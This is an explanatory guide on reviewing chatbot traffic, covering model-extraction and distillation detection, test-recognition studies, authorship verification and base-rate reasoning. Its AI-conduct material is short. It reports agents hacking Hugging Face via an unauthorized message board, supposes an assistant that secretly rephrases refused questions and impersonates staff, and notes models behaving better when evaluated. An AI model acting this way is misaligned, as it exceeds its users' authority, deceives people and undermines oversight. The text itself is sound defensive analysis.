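An operator may have good reason to block automated requests even when they are harmless, because thousands of them use up computing capacity and the terms of service may forbid automation. If the terms do forbid it, a reviewer can record the violation without suggesting that the user intended harm.

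### When the wording changes every time

An attacking program can use a language model to write each message from scratch, which leaves little shared wording for LPDetective to find, but the messages may still concentrate on unusual subjects. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) looked for this concentration in attacks that question a model many times to train a copy on its answers.

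Their detector converts each query into a point in a mathematical space, where queries with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares a batch of new queries with a sample of ordinary ones:

difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the ordinary sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. The researchers set the threshold by comparing batches of ordinary queries with one another, so they didn't need examples of attacks.

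Two older detectors that judge queries one at a time did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.495, which is about chance, and 0.701. The new detector did much better with large batches. When 5% of the queries came from an attacker, it flagged 1.2% of batches of 100 queries and 74.4% of batches of 1,500. When at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, it flagged nearly all batches at every size tested. An account's full history might therefore reveal an attack that no single conversation would.

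Liu and colleagues generated the attacks from sources such as Wikipedia text and medical questions, while the ordinary queries often came from other datasets. Some of the attacks were therefore probably easier to separate from ordinary use than real ones would be. The detector performed worst when the attackers' subjects resembled those of ordinary users. It also depends heavily on a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When the researchers mixed 5% attack queries into that sample, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of innocent batches, up from 1.1%. An operator that has never separated its bots from its customers may struggle to assemble a clean sample.

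Grouping conversations by subject has also exposed real abuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system at Anthropic that uses a language model to summarize conversations, groups similar summaries, and titles each group for analysts to examine. It helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues call this kind of coordinated misuse "invisible at the individual conversation level". To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that come from only one account or a few, so a script running from a single account could escape notice.

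### How Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns

Anthropic's February 2026 account of the distillation campaigns mentioned at the start describes these kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Kind | Could one transcript show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer | Text | Yes |
| Requests to grade answers against a set of criteria | Text | Yes |
| The same prompt structure, repeated with variations | Text | Only across many conversations |
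| Heavy concentration on a few abilities, such as coding | Text | Only across many conversations |
| Synchronized traffic from different accounts | Account and timing records | No |
| Shared payment methods | Payment records | No |
| Network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure | Network and request records | No |
| Activity that matched a rival's published product plans | Timing records and public information | No |
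| Reports of the same behaviour from other companies | Outside information | No |

The two kinds of request that could appear in a single transcript both have common innocent explanations. Students ask chatbots to explain the reasoning behind an answer, and teachers ask them to mark essays against a list of criteria.

Anthropic used request metadata to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

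The attackers also hid among ordinary customers. They bought access through services that resell it using large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with unrelated ones. A reviewer who opened one of the unrelated conversations would have seen an ordinary customer's request, even though the account was fraudulent.

Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Each request contained the same added instruction. Investigators could have recognized that instruction in a single transcript, but only if they already knew it was part of a campaign.

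The September account also describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger attack. Someone who read only one of these requests could have recognized it as a bypass attempt but could not have known about the thousands of others.

### Real people's messages sent by a program

Some of the text in these campaigns came from real people who had no part in the attack. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed their own users' conversations to Claude. In some cases, Moonshot and DeepSeek customers thought they were using those companies' models but received Claude's answers.

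A reviewer could correctly judge that a person wrote such a message for an ordinary reason and still be looking at part of a distillation attack. The customer wanted an answer and the company that forwarded the message wanted training data, but only the customer's purpose is evident from the text.

The number of messages per account can look ordinary too. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day. Some accounts may have sent far more than others, but if they shared the work evenly, a limit of 100 messages a day per account would have missed the campaign. Anthropic therefore looks for networks of related accounts and tries to trace them to one organization before taking action.

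NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also advises AI companies to monitor prompts, accounts and networks together, and to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The agencies want AI companies to compare findings with each other, because the attackers spread their requests over several companies to avoid detection by any one of them.

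### Recognizing a test

Automated traffic also includes tests run by researchers and operators. Some tests consist of exam questions or programming tasks that nobody needs done, and their wording can reveal that they are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models recognize such tests. The main concern was that a model might behave better when it knows it is being evaluated, but a reviewer also has to decide whether a transcript came from a test or from real use.

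The collection contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve language models acted as judges, and no human readers took part. Each judge read a transcript and answered up to five binary questions, such as whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good response would look like. The judge's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to an evaluation. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions that worked best for each judge.

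The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models tested from each company, the newest scored best, so current models may well do better.

Part of this performance could come from the makeup of the collection. About 76% of the evaluations were chat-style, compared with 56% of the real conversations, and the rest involved AI agents using tools. A judge that called every chat-style transcript a test would therefore have an AUROC of:

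0.5 × (1 + 0.763 − 0.565) ≈ 0.60

The judges clearly did better than that, but their margin over 0.60 is a fairer measure of their skill than their margin over 0.5.

The labels are also unclear where testing and attacking overlap. The "real use" group includes 20 prompts from a project in which people deliberately attacked a chatbot, while prompts from a public hacking competition count as evaluations, even though people in both projects were trying to make a model misbehave. Ordinary users also test chatbots out of curiosity, and Tamkin and colleagues found more such conversations in the LMSYS collection than in Anthropic's own traffic.

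### Judges react to the chatbot's replies

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's half of the conversation affected the judges' scores. They took real coding sessions with six different models and had the same six models judge all of them. Because every session was real use, the model that wrote the replies should have made no difference to the scores, but it explained 11.25% of their variance. Every judge scored Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use.

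Users of one model might have had different tasks from users of another. To test this, the researchers kept only the first user message from each session and showed it to the judge with either the original reply or a new one the judge had written. The sessions from Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests with the original replies but the most like tests with the new ones, so the style of the original replies had reversed the ranking.

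This could mislead a review team that uses a language model to sort transcripts. If the pharmacy moved its chatbot to a new model, the number of conversations marked as tests might change even though customers were writing as before. The team could also have the sorting model read the user's messages without the chatbot's replies and compare the two results, though the second reading would lack useful context, such as whether the user was responding to a refusal.

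The choice of judge model mattered even more, explaining 27% of the variance in the same experiment. In one transcript, the user asked for a spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as a clear sign of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 classified the request as practical work, on the grounds that people review real work too.

In the experiment with the six models, the judges also mistook real coding sessions for evaluations in roughly half of their answers about them. These answers came from two standard questions instead of the ones chosen for each judge, so better questions might lower the rate. A reviewer should still be careful about dismissing a suspicious transcript as a test because a model classified it as one.

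None of this would help much with the pharmacy's nightly checks, because an engineer who wants a realistic test will copy messages from real customers. The engineers can solve this by recording what they send and when.

### Probing that no person intended

AI agents can now produce hostile or suspicious traffic that no person asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack.

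Their target was a company's systems, but an agent could also go further than its user intended when talking to a chatbot. Suppose the carer asks her AI assistant to find out what is in her mother's order. If the chatbot refuses, the assistant might, without telling her, reword the question four times and then claim to be a member of staff. The transcript would contain an automated bypass attempt, even though the carer only asked about an order and never decided to lie.

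## Telling whether two conversations have the same author

Reviewers can use repeated wording to link conversations that come from one script. When someone writes each message from scratch, reviewers have to rely on the person's writing style and topics instead.

If the pharmacy bans a user for trying to get strangers' prescriptions and a new account starts asking similar questions a week later, a reviewer might need to tell whether the same person is using it. A reviewer might also find three conversations that each ask for a different detail about the same customer, and want to know whether one person was collecting all of them.

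### Attribution and verification

Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a list of known people. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. *Authorship Verification based on the Likelihood Ratio of Grammar Models* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attribution problem can be split into a series of verification problems, one for each person on the list.

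The simplest kind of attribution assumes that the author is on the list of candidates. If the pharmacy compares a new user with its 20 banned users, one of the 20 will always be the closest match, even if the new user is a carer who has never contacted the pharmacy before. The reviewer therefore needs verification, or a form of attribution that allows the answer "none of these".

### From writing style to a likelihood ratio

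These methods often measure very simple features. Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, used twelve, including average word length, message length, and the shares of characters that are capitals, digits or punctuation marks. Three of the twelve measure how varied the vocabulary is. The simplest of these is the number of different words divided by the total number. "Can you tell me if you can help me" has nine words, six of them different, so the ratio is 0.67. Longer texts repeat more words, which is one reason to compare samples of equal length.

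Other methods count common words. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* uses the 140 most frequent words and punctuation marks in its collection, such as "the", "I" and the comma, because people need them whatever they are writing about.

A method then has to turn the measurements into a score. Similarity alone isn't enough, because two strangers may both write without capitals. Ishihara's method compares the difference between two samples with how much one person's writing usually varies and how much writing differs between people. It estimates both kinds of variation from a background collection of other people's texts. A shared habit that is rare in that collection, such as heavy use of semicolons in chat, raises the score more than a common one.

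The score still isn't a likelihood ratio, because it may be systematically too high or too extreme. To correct it, the researcher runs the method on pairs of texts whose authorship is known and fits a line:

log likelihood ratio = a × score + b

The values of a and b are those that make the ratios fit the known pairs best. This step is called calibration.

### Ishihara's chat logs

The most relevant forensic results come from real chat messages. *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features* (Ishihara, 2017) used messages from 115 people, taken from an archive of chat logs that prosecutors used as evidence against paedophiles. The method distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with about 76% accuracy using 500-word samples and about 94% using 2,500-word samples. Average word length, the share of punctuation and the richness of vocabulary worked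 well at every sample size.

Ishihara's main measure was the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalizes ratios that point the wrong way, and penalizes them more heavily the stronger they are:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

When two texts have different authors, a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a single author adds a penalty of 3.5, and a ratio of 100 adds 6.7. A ratio of 1/10, which correctly favours different authors, adds only 0.14. A perfect method has an average penalty of 0. A method that always answers "1", meaning no evidence either way, has an average penalty of exactly 1, so any method that averages above 1 is worse than no method.

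The log-likelihood-ratio cost was 0.683 for 500-word samples and 0.217 for 2,500-word samples. For a reviewer who starts with a 50% chance that the author is the same, these figures can be read as the share of uncertainty that remains on average. The shorter samples removed about a third of the uncertainty, and the longer ones removed nearly four-fifths.

In the companion study, Ishihara added two more procedures, which measure how well the sequences of three words or three characters in one sample predict those in the other. Ishihara then used a weighted sum to combine the three scores into one likelihood ratio. The table gives the cost and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the method misses same-author pairs as often as it wrongly matches different authors.

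| Words per sample | Cost, features only | Equal error rate, features only | Cost, fused | Equal error rate, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.68 | 23% | 0.54 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 17% | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 10% | 0.15 | 5% |
| 2,500 | 0.21 | 5% | 0.20 | 2% |

Fusion helped most with the shorter samples, where a reviewer most needs help. But the test set contained only 39 people, and therefore 39 same-author pairs, so a 10% error rate means about four missed pairs. Ishihara also tried many combinations of features and reported the best for each sample length, apparently choosing them on the same test pairs, which would make the results look a little too good.

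A more obvious problem was that the small sample inflated the strongest ratios. The largest was above 10²², which is stronger than DNA evidence, and Ishihara calls it unrealistic. After a correction for the size of the database, the best system's ratios in favour of a single author were at most 28.

The people in the archive were also unusually easy to compare because they wrote a lot and all had the same kind of conversation for the same purpose. Ishihara processed the logs of 383 people, but only 115 had written enough for two separate samples of 2,500 words. At around ten words per message, even the study's shortest samples would need 50 messages to a chatbot in each of the two conversations being compared.

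### What a match is worth

If a method wrongly matches 24% of different-author pairs and misses 24% of same-author pairs, a match has this likelihood ratio:

0.76 / 0.24 ≈ 3.2

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a new account belongs to a particular banned user, which is odds of 1 to 999. A match multiplies those odds by 3.2, raising the chance to about 0.3%. With error rates of 6%, a match would multiply the odds by 0.94 / 0.06, or about 15.7, and the chance would still be only about 1.5%.

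The same matches look very different if the reviewer already had good reason to suspect the account:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, 24% error rates | 3.2 | 0.3% | 76% |
| Match, 6% error rates | 15.7 | 1.5% | 94% |
| Ishihara's upper limit | 28 | 2.7% | 97% |

If the new user asks for the same stranger's order and quotes the same order number, a reviewer might reasonably start with a probability near one half that both conversations have the same author. Most of that suspicion would come from the order number. A carer and her brother might also both ask about their mother's order, and a weak match in style should do little to persuade the reviewer that they are one person.

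Searching a list creates many more chances for a false match. With a 6% false positive rate and 20 banned users, the probability that an innocent newcomer matches at least one of them is:

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71

This assumes the 20 comparisons are independent, which they won't quite be. Still, a reviewer who reports only the one match, without the 19 non-matches, would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

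These calculations use only the verdict "match". A calibrated method gives each pair its own ratio, so a pair far more similar than the threshold requires can count as stronger evidence. The reviewer should use that ratio if it is available.

### Short messages

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, report that the median conversation in their WildChat data contained 45 words from the user, less than a tenth of Ishihara's shortest sample. Joining three fragments of a suspected campaign would give a reviewer a longer sample, but it assumes the fragments have the same author, which is what the reviewer wants to find out.

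*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) seems to show that short texts are manageable. It tested 47 neural models, without training them for the task, on documents in ten languages. The best equal error rate was 10.4% on texts of one to ten tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words) and 4.8% on texts of more than 500 tokens.

However, much of this probably comes from recognizing the language. The researchers compared each text with all the others in the test pool, apparently across languages. Based on the ten languages' shares of the whole collection, only about 13% of random pairs are in the same language. If each author writes in one language, a program that recognized only the language would have an equal error rate of about 12%, so 10.4% is not much of an improvement. This comparison is rough because the shortest texts may have a different mix of languages.

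Finding the author was much harder. The best model ranked a text by the right author among its top five candidates for 26% of texts overall. The best figures were 19% for the shortest group and 54% for the longest.

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), one of two studies based on real chatbot prompts, uses 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The median message was 98 characters long. When the author was certain to be one of these users, the best system picked the right person from a single message 64% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

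The results were much worse when the author might not be on the list. The researchers compared messages from known users with those users' own profiles, and messages from newcomers with the profile of the known user they most resembled. The lowest equal error rate was 38%, so the verdict "this is one of our known users" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (0.62 / 0.38). A comparison with one particular user would produce fewer false matches than this search through more than 800 people.

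Even the 64% may be due in large part to repeated tasks. Patel and colleagues chose the users with the most prompts, and the filters they list don't remove duplicates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found large numbers of WildChat prompts that used identical templates for jobs such as translation. A system may be able to recognize a user's template without detecting much about how that user writes. Ten measures of style alone, such as punctuation and sentence length, identified only 25% of users, which Patel and colleagues attribute partly to people changing their style with the task.

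The labels in WildChat are also unreliable, because it identifies users by a scrambled form of their network address. A family on one connection can count as one user, and someone who chats from both home and work can count as two. Counting one person as two would make a good method look worse than it is.

Pham and colleagues tested whether AI companies could identify customers who use an anonymizing service. They removed most of the duplicated material and combined the network address with browser and language settings. For each conversation, they looked for the most similar earlier one by a known user. When they allowed false matches for 10% of new users, they correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known users in WildChat. If new and known users were equally common, at most half of the users the method matched would be correctly identified.

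The method did much better on programmers using coding agents, identifying at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of them. It had only about 30 programmers to choose from, and programmers often return to the same project. The researchers had removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but the work described could still identify the programmer.

### Different subjects and kinds of writing

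A banned user who previously asked about prescriptions may come back to ask about delivery times. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* tested how such changes of topic affect authorship comparisons, using Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words. When an author's two reviews concerned household goods and electronics, topics that overlap a good deal, the average log-likelihood-ratio cost, a measure of error, was 0.53. It was 0.78 when the reviews concerned beauty products and films.

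The average cost rose much further, to about 1.29, when the researchers kept the beauty and film reviews but used the household and electronics reviews as background and calibration data. A cost that high is worse than having no evidence. The method still separated same-author from different-author pairs about as well as before, but its likelihood ratios were now misleading. A reviewer who applied a method calibrated on product reviews to a pharmacy's chat could face the same problem without any warning, because the method would still produce precise-looking numbers.

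The kind of writing used for comparison matters at least as much. Nini and colleagues cite a test of the well-known impostors method by Halvani, a co-author. The method repeatedly compares a disputed text with the suspect's writing and with texts by other people, the "impostors", using a different random set of features each time. It accepts the suspect as the author only if their writing is consistently the closest to the disputed text. On chat logs, the method was 92% accurate when the impostor texts were also chat logs and 74% when they were blogs, but only 54% when they were business emails or academic articles.

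Versions of the impostors method won the 2013 and 2014 authorship verification contests at PAN, a yearly series of competitions in text analysis. A neural language model won in 2015. Researchers later found biases in the 2014 and 2015 data, including links between topics and authors that a program could exploit without recognizing anyone's style. The organizers took these biases into account from 2020, and the 2022 and 2023 contests required comparisons between different kinds of text, including written and spoken language in 2023. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) cites these later contests among the evidence that programs perform much worse when the kind of text changes.

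Investigators can reduce the influence of a conversation's topic by masking the words that reveal it. Nini and colleagues replace most content words with labels such as "noun" and keep words such as "of" and "the". They then measure how much better the grammar of the suspect's known texts predicts the disputed text than other people's grammar does. Masking improved accuracy on all twelve of their text collections. The method also handled unsuitable background data better than the impostors method did, although its accuracy still fell by 27 percentage points when it used academic papers to judge chat logs.

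Switching from a laptop to a phone could change how the same person's writing looks, because the phone may add capitals and correct spelling. Capitals and punctuation are among the features these methods count. Patel and colleagues used only opening messages, partly because users can pick up the chatbot's vocabulary as a conversation goes on. If that is common, two strangers might come to write more alike just by talking to the same chatbot.

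### Language models as authorship analysts

Language models can now compare the texts directly. Kiefer and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 4 on pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website and tested it on authors it hadn't seen. The two texts in each pair came from different discussions, stories or reviews, to stop the model from relying on a shared subject. Forum posts were the hardest. They averaged 173 words, and the best F1 score on them was 0.78. Half the pairs had the same author, so if the two error rates were equal, each would be 22% and a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. That is slightly better than Ishihara's simpler features achieved with 500 words.

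The scores were higher for German reviews (0.89) and for an English collection of tweets (0.90). They fell as the time between two texts increased. For reviews, the F1 score dropped from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. Much of the decline came soon after the first year, but the writing style of a user who returns a week after a ban has had little time to change.

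A language model without this training is a riskier choice. Earlier researchers had simply asked a Llama 3 model whether two texts from the English collection had the same author. It scored 0.77 on pairs of news articles and 0.79 on pairs of tweets, but only 0.40 when one text was an article and the other a tweet. Trained Gemma scored 0.87 on these mixed pairs. A reviewer who pastes two transcripts into a general chatbot and asks whether the same person wrote them is doing something closer to the Llama 3 test.

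Language models can also link accounts by what people reveal about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts clues to identity, searches for matching profiles and reasons about whether two accounts belong to the same person. With 99% of its reported matches correct, the system found 45.1% of the true matches between accounts on the technology forum Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of those between accounts in different Reddit communities about films.

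The gap suggests that success depends heavily on how much people say about their lives. A pharmacy transcript may contain a name, a street and an unusual medicine, or only an order number. If a new user mentions the same street and medicine as a banned user, the reviewer can check those details directly, and the match is easier to explain than a score. It doesn't prove who was typing, since a relative would know the same details.

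### Pasted text, AI polishing and disguise

Pasted text can create false matches. Two strangers who copy the same jailbreak from a forum will have nearly identical transcripts, but the match would show only that they used the same source. The reviewer should remove pasted material before comparing styles, though this may leave only a few words to compare, such as "try this".

Kiefer and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance made authors' styles more similar and increased false matches. They found no consistent drop in performance on texts written since ChatGPT appeared, but they didn't know which texts were written with AI help, and many fan fiction writers dislike using AI.

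Polishing might also make one person look like two. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested whether a language model could write like 50 real bloggers. On a measure of similarity in style, two samples by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and samples by different bloggers averaged 0.626. All the model's attempts averaged below 0.626, so they resembled the blogger less than another blogger's writing did. The model wrote these posts from summaries, and light correction of a person's own words should change the style less. But a carer who types one question herself and has an assistant write the next could easily seem to be two people.

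*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) similarly finds that prompting an LLM to imitate another person's writing does not fool verification methods. This gives some protection to an innocent customer whom an attacker wants to imitate. But a banned user has an easier task, because they only need to avoid sounding like themselves.

How well software can hide an author's identity seems to depend on what the detector measures. When Patel and colleagues used a program to fully paraphrase every prompt, their system's success rate fell from 64% to 43%, but swapping a few adjectives and adverbs for synonyms made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting had a negligible effect on their method, probably because their method relies more on subject matter, which rewriting is meant to preserve. A banned user who rewords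 everything but still asks for the same stranger's prescription may therefore still be matched by subject, even if not by style.

A person could also disguise their writing without software. Punctuation and capitals are easy to change, at least for six messages, while vocabulary and average word length are probably harder. The people in Ishihara's chat logs had little reason to expect anyone to compare their style, so the error rates may be too low for a user who knows the pharmacy is looking for them.

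### What a valid test would need

Forensic linguists can fairly reply that a method doesn't have to be accurate on every kind of text to be useful, as long as its likelihood ratios accurately reflect how weak the evidence is. In Nini and colleagues' twelve collections, the uncalibrated scores had costs between 1.6 and 18, so using them directly as likelihood ratios would have been worse than having no evidence. After calibration on suitable data, every cost was below 1, and for chat logs it was 0.254. The beauty and film reviews also had a cost below 1 when the background and calibration data matched the case.

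*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* therefore asks for tests that reproduce the conditions of the case and use relevant data. For the pharmacy, that would mean:

- **Known authors.** The pairs should come from customers who log in, because network addresses are too unreliable. Even then, somebody would have to exclude accounts that families share.
- **Realistic lengths.** If the banned user wrote 300 words and the new one 60, the test should compare samples of 300 and 60 words.
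- **Realistic differences.** The two conversations should be as far apart in time and subject as those in the case, and some pairs should involve a change from phone to computer.
- **Separate groups of people.** The background, calibration and test data should each come from different customers. Earlier simulations by Ishihara suggest that 40 to 60 authors can be enough to separate pairs nearly as well as possible, but calibration suffers more when there are few.
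- **Attempts to hide.** Volunteers could write a second conversation while trying not to be recognized, with and without an AI tool. Ordinary customers can't supply this part of the data.

The number of pairs also limits how strong a claim the test can support. If a method makes no false matches in 300 independent different-author pairs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a match would have a likelihood ratio of at most 100, even if the method never missed a same-author pair.

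The pharmacy should run the test before it accuses new customers of being previous ones. If the result is close to 1 for conversations as long as its real ones, the reviewer can't learn much from writing style about who is behind a new account and should leave style out of the decision.

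## How base rates change what a flag means

A weak match in writing style raised a suspicion that started at 0.1% to only about 0.3%, but raised one that started at 50% to 76%. How often a flag is right likewise depends on both the classifier's error rates and the base rate, and operators usually know much more about the error rates.

### A million invented conversations

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a million conversations in a year, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. An automatic screen checks every conversation, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. All these numbers are invented. The screen would produce these results:

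| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags (1.8%) are correct, so the queue holds about 55 innocent conversations for every malicious one. Someone who knows only that the screen "catches 90% of attacks" could easily assume that a flagged conversation is 90% likely to be malicious.

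The screen is still useful. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (0.90 / 0.05), so it raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to 1.8%. For an unflagged conversation, the probability falls to about 1 in 9,500. But a flagged conversation is still very likely to be innocent, because the starting odds of malice were only 1 to 999.

Now suppose that the screen looks for automated traffic instead, with the same error rates, and that 28.2% of the conversations are automated. (That was the bot share of messages in the Bing Copilot data, by Bing's own rules.) The screen would correctly flag 253,800 conversations and wrongly flag 35,900, so about 88% of its flags would be right. The only thing that changed was how common the target is:

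| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 28.2% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% |

As the bottom row shows, a developer who tests this screen on equal numbers of attacks and innocent conversations can truthfully report in the documentation that 95% of its flags were correct.

A better detector helps, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Shire and Kim's best detector had a likelihood ratio of about 80 against ordinary prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 7% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at that base rate, a screen with 90% sensitivity would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent conversations (a false positive rate of 0.09%).

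### Adding a second review

Even after a person reviews the flagged conversations, most of those still flagged can be innocent. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones. That leaves 720 malicious conversations and 9,990 innocent ones, so 6.7% of the conversations flagged at both stages are malicious. The reviewer also clears 180 malicious conversations, and the two stages together catch 72% of attacks.

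Two more reviewers with the same error rates would raise the share to 54%, but the process would then catch only 46% of attacks. These figures also depend on the errors being independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent conversation the screen has flagged than any other innocent conversation.

That is unlikely if the screen and the reviewer react to the same words. Suppose every conversation the screen wrongly flags contains alarming language, such as a customer asking what dose of a medicine would be fatal to a toddler. A reviewer might wrongly mark 20% of innocent conversations overall but 60% of these. The second review would then leave 29,970 false cases alongside the 720 true ones, so only 2.3% of the remaining cases would be malicious. If the reviewer marked every conversation with alarming language, the second review would remove none of the false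 flags.

The multiplier is therefore the reviewer's likelihood ratio on conversations the screen has already flagged, as with successive messages in a conversation. If the errors are independent, that ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In the toddler example, it is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. A team that measures its reviewers on a random mixture of conversations will get 4 when it needs 1.3.

Human reviewers don't necessarily repeat a detector's mistakes. Two annotators almost always agreed that Shire and Kim's harmless security prompts were benign, although the detectors had flagged many of them. Reviewers are also more likely to improve on an automated screen's judgment if they have evidence that the screen lacked. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who assess a flag using the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems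 may not fully capture intent. A reviewer who has only the transcript can add less, especially if the screen also processed the whole transcript.

A reviewer can also easily count the flag twice. The share of queued conversations that are malicious, 1.8%, already accounts for the flag. If the reviewer starts from that figure and multiplies the odds by 18 again because the system flagged the conversation, the estimate rises to about 25% without any new evidence.

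### Messages, conversations and users

A base rate is a share of something, and published figures use different units. The difference can be enormous, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, show without setting out to. They studied the chat logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model marked 133 messages in which a user seemed to express violent thoughts about others, and two of the researchers confirmed 82 of them. The same 82 messages can give any of these figures:

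| Unit | Calculation | Share with violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, including the chatbot's | 82 of 391,562 | 0.02% |
| Conversations | At most 82 of 4,761 | At most 1.7% |
| Users | Between 1 and 19 of 19 | 5% to 100% |
| Messages the model had marked | 82 of 133 | 61.7% |

The conversation figure is a maximum because several of the messages may come from the same conversation. None of these shares applies to chatbot users in general, since the researchers were looking for people who had come to harm.

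Figures from broader groups vary just as much:

| What researchers counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bot messages to Bing Copilot on one day | Message | 28.2% |
| Bot messages in WildChat | Message | 15.8% |
| Conversations with Claude for emotional support, advice or companionship | Conversation | 2.9% |
| US adults who report using chatbots for mental health | Person | 24% |
| Weekly chatbot users in the UK who had ever tried to get a refused output | Person | 25% |

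Moore and colleagues cite figures from earlier work for emotional support and mental health that differ by a factor of eight, though the subjects overlap. The figures come from different populations, but we should expect some gap anyway, because someone who discusses their mental health with a chatbot once a year counts fully in a survey of people but hardly at all in a sample of conversations.

The pharmacy needs the share of conversations that are malicious, and none of the five figures is that. The survey figure is especially easy to mistake for it because it concerns attempts to get round a refusal, but it is the share of people who had ever tried, for any reason. If a reviewer used that quarter as the share of malicious conversations, the invented screen's flags would appear to be right 86% of the time instead of 1.8%.

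The 28.2% figure is a share of messages, but the calculation above treated it as a share of conversations. If each bot sent one message per conversation and each person sent two, 44% of the conversations would be automated.

Error rates have units as well. A screen that wrongly flags 5% of innocent conversations will eventually flag most of its regular users. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent customer has at least one flag after 20 conversations is:

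1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Participants in Moore's study averaged about 250 conversations each. At that rate, an innocent person with 250 conversations would receive 12 or 13 false flags. Earlier flags are therefore weak evidence against a heavy user. A reviewer needs to know how many conversations the user has had and whether the earlier flags had the same innocent cause.

### Estimating the pharmacy's own base rate

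An operator could estimate its base rate of malicious conversations by having people read a random sample, including conversations the screen didn't flag. One difficulty is that the sample has to be large. If one conversation in a thousand is malicious, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Finding none in 3,000 would show only that the share is probably below 0.1%.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger difficulty. Suppose the reviewer from the example reads a very large random sample and marks 80% of malicious conversations and 20% of innocent ones:

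0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.20 = 0.2006

The reviewer would mark about 20% of conversations as malicious when the true share is 0.1%. If the operator knows the reviewer's error rates, it can work backwards:

true share = (share marked − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the correct rates, this gives (0.2006 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.1%. But if the operator believes the false positive rate is 19% when it is 20%, the result is 1.7%, which makes malicious conversations look 17 times as common as they are. When malicious conversations are rare and readers make mistakes, a published prevalence figure may mostly reflect the readers' errors.

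Moore and colleagues found a related problem when they used a language model to label chat logs. The model had trouble telling role play from what users really meant, even after they revised its instructions several times. They recommend "healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from such tools.

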